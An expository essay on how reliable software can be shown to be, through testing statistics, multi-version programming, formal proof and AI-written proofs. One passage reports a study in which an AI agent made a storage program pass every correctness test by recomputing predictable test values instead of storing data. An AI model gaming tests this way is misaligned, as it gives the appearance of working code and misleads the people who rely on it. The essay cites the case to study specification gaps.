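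In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to descend at 3.3 degrees but had instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed both settings as two digits. Airbus later changed it to show the descent rate as four digits, which suggests that designers could have prevented at least some of the deaths in this category. Leveson and Turner might have attributed these deaths to requirements faults, so their claim and MacKenzie's 3% conflict less than they first appear to.

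Nobody seems to have produced an equally broad count since. Even in hospitals, where reporting is fairly systematic, the totals are uncertain. A 2018 Gresham College lecture on computer-related harm cites official UK records of 10,800 events a year, from all causes, that seriously harmed or killed patients, and argues that this is an underestimate. The records do not count computer-related events separately.

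### Why the record is better than many expected

In 1996 Hoare, who had spent much of his career studying how to prove programs correct, asked why twenty years of pessimistic predictions had turned out wrong. Researchers had expected unreliable components to severely limit the size of software, yet very large programs were in daily use and almost nobody had proved them correct. He cited MacKenzie's work imprecisely, saying that software errors caused only ten or so of several thousand deaths, but the published figures also support his point that such deaths were rare.

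Part of Hoare's answer is careful management. Experienced colleagues review a project at every stage, from the requirements to the test results, and designers have to persuade them that it can safely continue. Testing also reveals how well the programmers work. If a program fails many of its tests, a good manager looks for faults in how the team wrote it, as a factory manager would re-examine the production line. This probably explains some of the Shuttle's record, but Ariane 5 also had extensive reviews, which involved all the main partners and outside experts and dealt with thousands of potential problems. The reviewers missed this one because they never fully analysed the limits of the alignment software.

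Another explanation is that the remaining faults rarely matter. People use even general-purpose programs in very similar ways, so early users soon run into most of the faults on the common paths, and programmers correct them. Hoare describes a mature system in which users discover 100 new faults a year, each so rare that it would not be expected to recur for 5,000 years. The code would then contain about

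100 × 5,000 = 500,000

such faults. Correcting 100 a year for a thousand years would remove only 100,000 of them, and so reduce the failure rate by just a fifth. Since corrections can also introduce faults, as some of Horizon's did, it can be sensible to leave them alone. Hoare offered this division between common and very rare faults as a conjecture and hoped that researchers would test it. Even if he is right, the rare faults stay rare only while people go on using a program in the same way, which the Army did not do with the Patriot.

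Users also adapt to faults. Hoare notes that programmers who find odd behaviour in a large system often change their own code to avoid it, because this is quicker than reporting it. Such workarounds keep systems running but can hide warning signs. The operator in Texas had learned to press a key whenever the Therac-25 stopped, and until March 1986 these stops had caused her only inconvenience.

Engineers can also build programs that tolerate their own faults. Hoare describes large systems that regularly check their own records and reset any that look wrong. In one kind of embedded system, these checks increased the average time between crashes from hours to months. They suit a telephone exchange, where losing an occasional call does little harm, but Hoare would not recommend them for air traffic control. Telephone networks can still have serious failures, and in 1990 a software fault disrupted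 AT&T's long-distance network for nine hours.

Changing software slowly also helps. In *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, Halpern (2005) rejected Parnas's pessimism and argued that software is usually among the most dependable parts of a project once people have some experience using it. Software never wears out, and a correction stays in place. But Halpern says that each time programmers revise software, it returns to its pre-release condition. This exaggerates the effect of a small change to a large program, but the Patriot and Shuttle faults both became serious after programmers had improved something else.

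Fixing software through use works only if people can survive its early failures. MacKenzie quotes the computer scientist David Benson, who asked for an example of a real-time system that worked adequately the first time anyone but its developers used it for something other than testing. He received one suggestion, which others disputed. This suggests that many of the reliable systems of the 1990s were unreliable at first, though Benson's informal appeal doesn't give a failure rate.

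MacKenzie attributes software's good safety record to engineers' distrust of it. They were slow to give computers control of anything dangerous, and when they did, they added hardware locks and backups to limit the damage. The Therac machines are the nearest thing to an experiment on whether such protections help. The same software fault blew fuses on the Therac-20, which had hardware locks, and killed patients on the Therac-25, which relied on software instead. MacKenzie worried that a good safety record would make designers less cautious and their systems less safe. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson reported in *The Therac-25* that many hardware engineers had great confidence in software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained.

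## How much can testing show about untested situations?

Hoare's conjecture that most faults in a mature program are very rare agrees with figures from IBM. In 1984 E. N. Adams published estimates of how often individual faults caused trouble in nine of the company's products. Adams estimated how long a single machine would run, on average, before each fault caused a failure, and sorted the faults into eight classes. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reprints the results, which are much the same for all nine products. For the first product, they were:

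| Average running time before the fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that nobody repairs any faults. The most frequent 1.9% of the faults cause about two thirds of the failures, while the rarest third cause less than 1%. The estimates for the rarest faults must be rough, since few customers can have encountered any one of them. Faults that nobody reported are missing from the table.

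Suppose a company tests this product on ten machines for six months, a total of 60 machine-months. A fault from the most frequent class has about a 96% chance of causing a failure in that time, but one from the rarest class has only a 0.1% chance. If 10,000 customers then use the product for a year, each of the rarest faults will cause about two failures among them. Testing therefore finds the faults that would have affected every customer but leaves rarer ones, which customers mostly run into one at a time. Rare faults can still add up, since 1,000 faults from the rarest class would together make the program fail about once every five years on each machine.

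Repairing faults as they appear brings smaller and smaller gains, because each fault takes longer to find than the last and removing it makes less difference. In Littlewood's figures for a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and repairs, and 1,054 seconds after 130. That is less than a fourfold improvement for almost twelve times as much testing.

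### How long a clean run has to be

Testers can learn about the remaining faults by running the finished program unchanged and counting the failures. The best possible result is no failures. Suppose the program fails at a constant average rate of r times per hour. If we divide t hours into n short intervals, the chance of no failure in one interval is about 1 − rt/n. The chance of no failure in all t hours is about (1 − rt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rt) as the intervals get shorter.

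For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, the run must be so long that a program failing at rate r would get through it only 5% of the time:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r.

This means that a program that isn't good enough would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that a program that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same formula applies to systems that act only on demand, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. For engineers to be 99% confident that such a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, it must handle about 4,600 demands in a row without failing. For one in 10,000, it must handle about 46,000. According to Littlewood, engineers ran a test on that scale for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England.

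Aircraft flight-control software may have to meet a target of one failure in a billion hours. The same division, which also gives the miles a driverless car would have to cover, then requires

3 / 10^−9 = 3 billion hours ≈ 340,000 years.

Ten thousand copies running side by side would still need 34 years without a single failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through this problem at NASA for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met the target would average 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten test copies, which would reduce the average wait to 114,000 years.

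They did find one kind of system that people could test to this standard, a program that rarely receives input. If a program handles one input a month and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test takes 16 days. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so the computer can't test inputs much faster than they arrive in real use. Someone also has to work out whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program.

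To try to avoid the wait, testers can measure how quickly a program improves as they repair it and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment on six small programs. In one of them, the chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed the first few faults. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the flight-control target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

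Extending the trend also means trusting the latest repair, which may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood recommends that assessors of safety-critical software count only the failure-free running since the last change, as if the program were new. Halpern's view of revised software is reasonable as a rule for counting evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the limit in a form that is easier to remember. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and we knew little about it beforehand, it has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate as equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving a further s hours is then the average of e^(−r(t+s)) over all rates, divided by the average of e^(−rt):

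(1 / (t + s)) / (1 / t) = t / (t + s).

When s equals t, this is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, we could be 90% sure of only the next 111.

The answer depends on which starting assumption represents "little" knowledge. Another common assumption gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance from 50% to 71%. Under either assumption, a thousand hours of running isn't useful evidence about a billion hours.

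These limits apply to what people can show about a program's reliability before it goes into use. The program may be much more reliable than anyone can show. Littlewood says that the service records of recent airliners vindicated the claims made for them before they flew. The engineers who made those claims seem to have judged well, but passengers on the first flights had to rely on that judgement.

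Littlewood and Strigini concluded that society could deploy such systems with limited confidence, decline to deploy them, or accept a less demanding target for some of them, at least at first. They wanted people to treat this choice as a political decision about acceptable risk, rather than claim more than the technical evidence supports.

### When real use differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use, so they have to match the operational profile. Suppose a shop tests a new till on 30,000 ordinary sales and finds no failures. By the 3/r rule, it can be 95% confident that the till gets fewer than one sale in 10,000 wrong. The shop then starts to accept gift cards, which customers use in 1% of sales, and the till gets one gift-card sale in ten wrong. Even if it never fails on an ordinary sale, its overall failure rate is now

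0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one sale in 1,000, ten times the limit that the shop thought it had established.

The test results contained no information about gift cards, so they would have been the same whether the till got all of them right or all of them wrong. Another million ordinary sales would have lowered the supposed limit to about three in a million, leaving the shop even more confident and further from the truth. But if 1% of the original 30,000 tests had used gift cards, the shop would have seen about 30 failures.

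The same thing happened to the Ariane 5 alignment program, which had flown on Ariane 4 but never at the new rocket's speed. Attackers also break the assumption, because they choose their inputs.

Engineers can sometimes reproduce real use well in testing. Littlewood points to flight and nuclear software, where accurate simulation has long been possible, and to industrial projects where later use confirmed the failure rates predicted from testing. These successes depend on knowing the environment in which the software will run, and Littlewood warns that nobody can use results from one environment to calculate a program's reliability in another.

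Even tests that cover the right situations can provide less evidence than their number implies. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but inputs that trigger a fault often lie close together, and testers may try many similar inputs. If the shop's 30,000 sales were 3,000 sales each repeated ten times with trivial changes, the 95% limit would be one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a nuclear protection system and found that assuming independence can make the conclusions extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test without failing.

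Faster computers have made long tests more practical, but these doubts remain. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011 and noted that engineers could simulate far more hours of operation than in the early 1990s, but also had to trust the software that supplies the inputs and checks the answers. If there is a 1% chance that the checking program can't detect a serious failure, a billion passed tests won't reduce that chance.

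### Do separately written programs fail separately?

One proposed way around the limit is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion (3 × (10^−6)^2). Modest testing of each version could then support a much stronger reliability claim about the three together.

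Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

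Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but rounding can change the answer when the angles are almost equal. In another case, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. If they do, the angle is 180 degrees when measured at the middle point and zero when measured at an end point. More than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities. This omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on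 all 37 of those inputs. About half of the 45 faults involved at least two programs.

Programs can also fail together when their authors make unrelated mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 90% of inputs are so easy that no version fails, and that each version fails on 1% of the rest. Each fails on 0.1% of all inputs, so independence would predict shared failures on one input in a million. The real figure is

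0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, ten times as many, even though neither programmer influenced the other.

The students also predicted the reliability of their own programs. Of the 21 who gave a figure, 15 said less than 99%, and every program turned out to be more than 99% reliable. The students look underconfident, unlike the people who built spreadsheets, but the question was ambiguous. Some may have given the chance that their program contained no faults. In that case the median answer of 95% was far too high, since only six of the 27 programs passed all of the million tests.

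Algirdas Avižienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, objected strongly to the experiment. He and three former students argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise with a small problem and too little testing. Avižienis conjectured that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. He and his colleagues also cited their own study of six versions, in which identical faults were rare.

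In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, while those in an earlier experiment by one of the critics failed on 27%. They accepted that the critic's inputs may have been harder. They also said that the study of six versions had not reported failure rates or tested for independence. Counting identical faults was not enough to show independence, they argued, because apparently unrelated faults could make programs fail on the same input. The study's specification was longer than theirs, at 64 pages against 6, partly because it told the programmers which algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ.

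The best evidence for the 1986 experiment's finding came from a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also found that failures were not independent. The objection that the programmers were students is harder to settle, since none of these experiments used professional teams. In the 1986 experiment, the most experienced real-time programmer's program did share several faults with other participants' programs, but that is only one person.

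Knight and Leveson objected to assuming that versions fail independently when calculating how much extra versions help, not to using several versions. In their data, groups of three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for single programs.

AI coding tools have made it easier to repeat Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. They then ran the 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests on a million more. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had not blamed the specification for the shared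 faults they found.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures in the million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than two thirds of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) studies the same question with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. It measures separately how differently the programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs.

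More experiments can't show that versions of a program fail independently at the level of reliability aircraft need. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would probably never see them fail together. If the testers then assumed independence, they would calculate a failure rate of 3 in 10 billion per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

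### What other evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, for example from reviewing its design, analysing parts of the code or using some of it elsewhere. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but assessors normally have to give a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the worst result consistent with them.

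Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general formula for this worst case. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a shutdown system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, but has no view about how bad it might otherwise be. The assessor wants to know how likely the system is to handle the next 1,000 demands. Without any testing, the worst case is that the system is certain to fail if it misses the target, which gives

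0.9 × 0.9999^1000 ≈ 81%.

After 4,600 demands without a failure, the worst case rises to about 90%, because a terrible system would almost certainly have failed by now. The most damaging remaining possibility is a system that fails on about three demands in 10,000. Such a system had a fair chance of passing the test but fails often enough to cause trouble later. Someone with the same test results but no prior evidence would get about 82% from the t / (t + s) rule, so the two kinds of evidence together support a stronger claim than either does alone.

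The method assumes the worst only about what the assessor did not specify. If the 90% came from reviewers who had overlooked a new operating condition, their mistake would carry over into the result. Salako and Muhammad point out that the worst case for one claim may not be the worst case for another, and that their formula assumes the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao let assessors include their doubts about independence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes using these methods to assess programs that sort things into two classes and the safety of autonomous vehicles.

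Industrial standards have been less likely to quantify software reliability. DO-178B, the avionics standard of the 1990s, set no numerical limit on software errors after verification because no method of estimating them was good enough. It relied on careful development instead. Littlewood agreed that good practice was necessary but found no evidence that it was sufficient to achieve a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The quality of a process is also better evidence about the average program it produces than about a particular program, which may be worse.

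IEC 61508, a general safety standard for industrial electronics, sorts systems into four levels by how critical they are and recommends stricter practices at higher levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at the top level while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that its users still did not agree on what reliability they could claim by following its practices. Meanwhile, reliability targets had tightened from at most one failure in 10 million demands for the protection system of Sizewell B to one in a billion for a newer British reactor design.

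Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether and think that asking for them encourages self-deception. Others argue that a failure probability of one in a billion is impossible to demonstrate, and use this to defend standards that don't require a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied that anyone who says one set of practices is safer than another is already making a claim about how often accidents will happen. They also corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could claim, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and a few lines of code with no operating system can support a much stronger claim than an air traffic control network.

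A safety case is a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Chapter 15 Dependability and Security Assurance*, a set of textbook slides, explains that developers of critical systems may have to present one to a customer or regulator. For Sizewell B, assessors considered the development process, extensive tests and an unusually large automated analysis of the code. But the analysis could not handle some of the most complex code, and the tests available at the time did not represent real demands well enough to support a failure rate. The main protection software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The assessors agreed that the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000, and a review of the safety case for the whole plant showed that this was good enough.

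They reached that figure by informal judgement. Littlewood thought this was hard to avoid, because nobody knows exactly how much confidence a clean code analysis should add to that from a clean test, especially if both could miss the same fault. Diagrams of linked probabilities, called Bayesian belief networks, can keep an expert's judgements consistent with each other without making them correct.

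A better design can make the judgement easier. Sizewell B's main protection software had about 100,000 lines, but a much simpler hard-wired system stood behind it. In Littlewood's example, the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any design fault at all. Suppose that a faulty backup would fail every time the main system did. If the chance of a fault in the backup is unrelated to whether the main system fails, both fail on at most

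0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one demand in a million. This needs a weaker assumption than the independence that Knight and Leveson disproved, because it allows the two systems to fail on exactly the same demands. It does need a good reason to believe the 1%, which a mathematical proof might supply for a backup that simple.

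## Can mathematical proof replace testing?

A proof can cover cases that no test will ever reach, which is why one would help with something as simple as the backup system at Sizewell B. In formal verification, engineers write the specification as mathematics and then prove that the program meets it for every possible input. Take a function that returns the larger of two 32-bit whole numbers, a and b:

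if a > b, return a; otherwise, return b.

The specification is that the result must equal a or b and be at least as large as both. If a > b, the function returns a, which meets the specification because a is larger than b. Otherwise, b is at least as large as a, and the function returns b, which also meets it. These cases cover every input, so the function is right for all 2^64 pairs of numbers, including those nobody has tested.

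Suppose the programmer forgets to require that the result equal a or b. Somebody could then prove that a function meets the specification even if it always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer.

The proof also needs a model of the machine, a mathematical description of how the computer carries out each instruction. Suppose the function instead works out a − b and returns a if the answer is above zero, and b otherwise. This version is correct in ordinary arithmetic. But if a is 2,000,000,000 and b is −2,000,000,000, the difference is 4,000,000,000, which is too big for 32 bits. On a typical machine it wraps round to −294,967,296, and the function returns b, the smaller number. The program would fail here even if a proof based on ordinary arithmetic contained no mistakes.

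### The dispute about proving programs

Around 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A passed test rarely rules out a fault, but a long run without failures is evidence that any remaining faults seldom cause them.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis replied in 1979 that proofs about programs would never earn the trust that mathematicians give to theorems. Mathematicians find mistakes in each other's proofs by reading them, explaining them to colleagues and using the results in their own work. The three argued that proofs about real programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this.

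Computers have since largely answered the complaint about reading proofs. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), check every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared its full confidence in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

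People still have to read the statement that the computer has proved. Mathematicians agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long ago, but each new program needs its own statement. In *Breaking provably secure systems*, Lipton (2010) recalls a researcher who wrote a formula that he believed captured the security of his operating system. Lipton showed him on the blackboard that the formula was true of any function, so proving it would have revealed nothing about the system.

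The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean display a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Programmers have written Lean's core checking program, its *kernel*, in several languages so that they can compare the results. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that these kernels will share more faults than one would hope, but that comparing them will still help.

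The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988: a proof is about an abstract program, and reasoning alone can't guarantee what a physical computer will do. This is true, but the same limit applies to an engineer's calculations about a bridge. People trust those calculations because similar ones have worked before, so it makes sense to ask how often proved programs have failed.

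### How proved programs have held up

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions for the processor, so a faulty compiler can make a correct program go wrong. CompCert is a C compiler whose main translation steps have a machine-checked proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major successes of formal verification on large software.

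In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compared CompCert, a C compiler largely proved correct, with ordinary compilers. They used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they could detect faults without working out the correct output. In three years they reported more than 325 faults. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a function so that it reported 1 as greater than 255.

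CompCert also failed, but only in parts that nobody had proved correct. The researchers found no faults in its proved middle section, which rearranges programs to make them run faster, even after about six years of processor time, according to a passage from their paper quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). They found faults in the middle sections of all the other compilers.

This is good evidence for proof because the same tests were run on both kinds of compiler. But ordinary compilers later improved. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million random programs through a newer CompCert and GCC, and found no faults in CompCert and only one in GCC. A few weeks later, another million programs revealed no faults in CompCert, GCC or a third compiler, Clang. By the 3/r rule, a clean run of a million gives 95% confidence that a compiler mistranslates fewer than about three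 in a million such programs. It is much weaker evidence about programs unlike those Csmith generates. In 2011 its programs did not use recursion, where a function calls itself, or arithmetic with fractions.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late and machines can crash at any moment. Each of the three had a machine-checked proof that its protocol, the set of rules by which the computers keep their copies consistent, worked as specified. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no faults in the proved protocols, whereas mature systems without proofs had many. They did find 16 faults elsewhere:

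| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | One specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Code linking the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | One lost message could hide an update from some users permanently |

Most of the 11 faults in the linking code came from wrong assumptions about the environment it ran in. One system, Chapar, used algorithms that assume a reliable network, but it sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Another, Verdi, assumed that a user's request would always arrive whole, and its server crashed when only part of one arrived.

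All three systems were research prototypes, and 16 faults are too few for an exact breakdown. But the faults were concentrated in a few hundred lines of specifications, tools and linking code. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a toolkit for testing those lines, and it detects 13 of the 16 faults. The proofs greatly reduced the amount of code that needed testing, but some testing was still necessary.

Proof used to take far too much work for most software. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel with a proof that its C code meets its specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 435 lines of C per person-year, or two per working day. At the same rate, a kernel of 30 million lines, which is smaller than Linux, would take about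 70,000 person-years. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a faulty C compiler could undermine the result, because the proof covered the C code and not the instructions that the processor runs.

Some organisations still thought the effort worthwhile. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used formal methods to build flight-control software for a helicopter, then invited expert hackers to break into it. The hackers failed. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* says that hackers with the access they had almost always get in. One failed attack can't show how often the software would fail, but it is a harder test than ordinary flying because hackers look for the rare cases where software fails.

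### Proofs written by AI

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce. Language models make mistakes, but these matter less here than in most work because a proof checker rejects a faulty proof and the model tries again, so nobody has to trust the model or read the proof.

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem tried this on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

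The specifications came from existing fuzz tests. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes input to the library. For 239 entry points, Claude proved that the program will exit normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing a check written into the code. Rocq checked the proofs. The number of possible inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits, so fuzz testing could only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

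The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design. They assume a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. They cover the compiled instructions, so a faulty compiler can't undermine them. But compiling the same library for an ordinary laptop produces different instructions, which the proofs do not cover. The programs do only one thing at a time, so the proofs do not address timing faults like the one in the Therac-25.

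An image library that turned every photograph upside down would also satisfy the specification, unless its fuzz test checked for this. The figure of 123 libraries isn't a success rate either, because Anthropic also published specifications for programs it had failed to prove. Claude had to repair some programs before proving them. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists some of the faults Claude found, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzz testers rarely use inputs that large.

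Other AI-written proofs cover more than crashes. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GB returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which Claude looked for faults in the code with the proofs removed. After more than 105 million fuzz tests, Claude had found no memory faults in the proved code.

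Testing did find two faults outside the proved code. When a program asks for memory, Lean's supporting software adds 24 bytes to the request. If the request is close to 2^64 bytes, the total is too large to store and wraps round to about 23, much as the shop till's total returned to zero. The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, which nobody had proved correct. It used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of billions of gigabytes could crash it.

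The theorem about compression would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged instead of compressing it. The agents proved other properties of lean-zip that rule this out, but a customer who saw only that theorem might not think to ask whether the program compresses anything.

### Checking the specification

A programmer who relies on tests predicts that the program will handle untested inputs as well as it handled the tested ones. A proof removes the need for that prediction, but someone must still predict that the specification includes everything users need and that the model of the machine and its surroundings matches real conditions.

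*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the possible mistakes in these predictions the requirement gap and the model gap. It describes an AI agent that had to speed up a data storage program. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test values were predictable, so the new program worked them out again when asked. Nobody had written down that a storage program must store what users give it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought of this requirement either.

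Trying to prove that CrowdStrike's Falcon never reads past the end of a list would have exposed the missing 21st value, without requiring any knowledge of cyberattacks. But the Ariane 5 alignment software did what its specification required, so engineers could have proved that it met the specification and still lost the rocket.

Krentsel and colleagues doubt that anyone can show that these gaps are closed in a changing world. People find it easier to judge a particular result than to state a general rule, and they often discover what they want only when they see the program in use. For example, a company may see an AI agent pay a large refund and only then realise that a person should approve such payments. Krentsel and colleagues propose watching the program in use and revising the requirements whenever people object to what it does. This approach suits refunds better than radiation machines,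 because a radiation machine may kill someone before anyone objects.

Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, adds that some of the knowledge a specification needs has never been written down. When a chemical company moved its operators into a central control room with data from the whole plant, they had less control than the company expected, because experienced operators had been noticing small changes in smell and sound as they walked around. A specification based on the plant's instruments would have left out these changes. Shaw thinks that for most software, people should decide how good it needs to be and stop there, since preventing a failure often costs more than the failure itself.

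An Anthropic experiment suggests how much a good specification helps. The company gave its model Claude Mythos 5 code containing 21 known faults, each of which broke a rule that the program should have followed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model found 8 of the 21 when it had to work out the rule itself and reason informally about whether the code obeyed it, and all 21 when researchers supplied the rule. That probably exaggerates the value of a specification, because the researchers narrowed the model's search by supplying exactly the rule that the code broke, and in practice nobody knows beforehand which rule that will be.

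The main reply to these worries is that a specification is usually much shorter than the program, so people can inspect it more thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues give this as one reason to trust proofs, and their results mostly support it, since only 2 of the 16 faults they found were in specifications. But inspection takes skill, and there may be several documents to compare. Anthropic and its partners built FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular AI model produced a particular reply. It exists as a paper, a formal description in Lean and running code, and the team does not promise that the three agree. A person has to read the Lean statements, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

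### The precedent of provable security

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on cryptography, feared that people would prove an AI design safe and later discover that the proof, or its definition of "safe", was wrong. He pointed out that cryptographers often discover such errors, even after decades of work on security proofs.

MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives several examples in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption method that turns a message into a number, squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. He proved that anyone who could decrypt messages efficiently could also find the two primes, which mathematicians believe is very hard when n is large.

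Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker might trick the owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Suppose n is 77. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the owner 23, the remainder after dividing by 77. The numbers below 77 whose squares leave that remainder are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the owner's software replies with 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. The attacker now has both primes, 7 and 11, and can read every message encrypted with the owner's key. A reply of 32 also works, and if the reply is 10 or 67, which doesn't reveal the primes, the attacker can try again with another number.

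Rabin's proof was sound, but its definition of security left out attackers who could get messages decrypted. The attack works because decrypting reveals the primes, which is the same fact the proof relies on.

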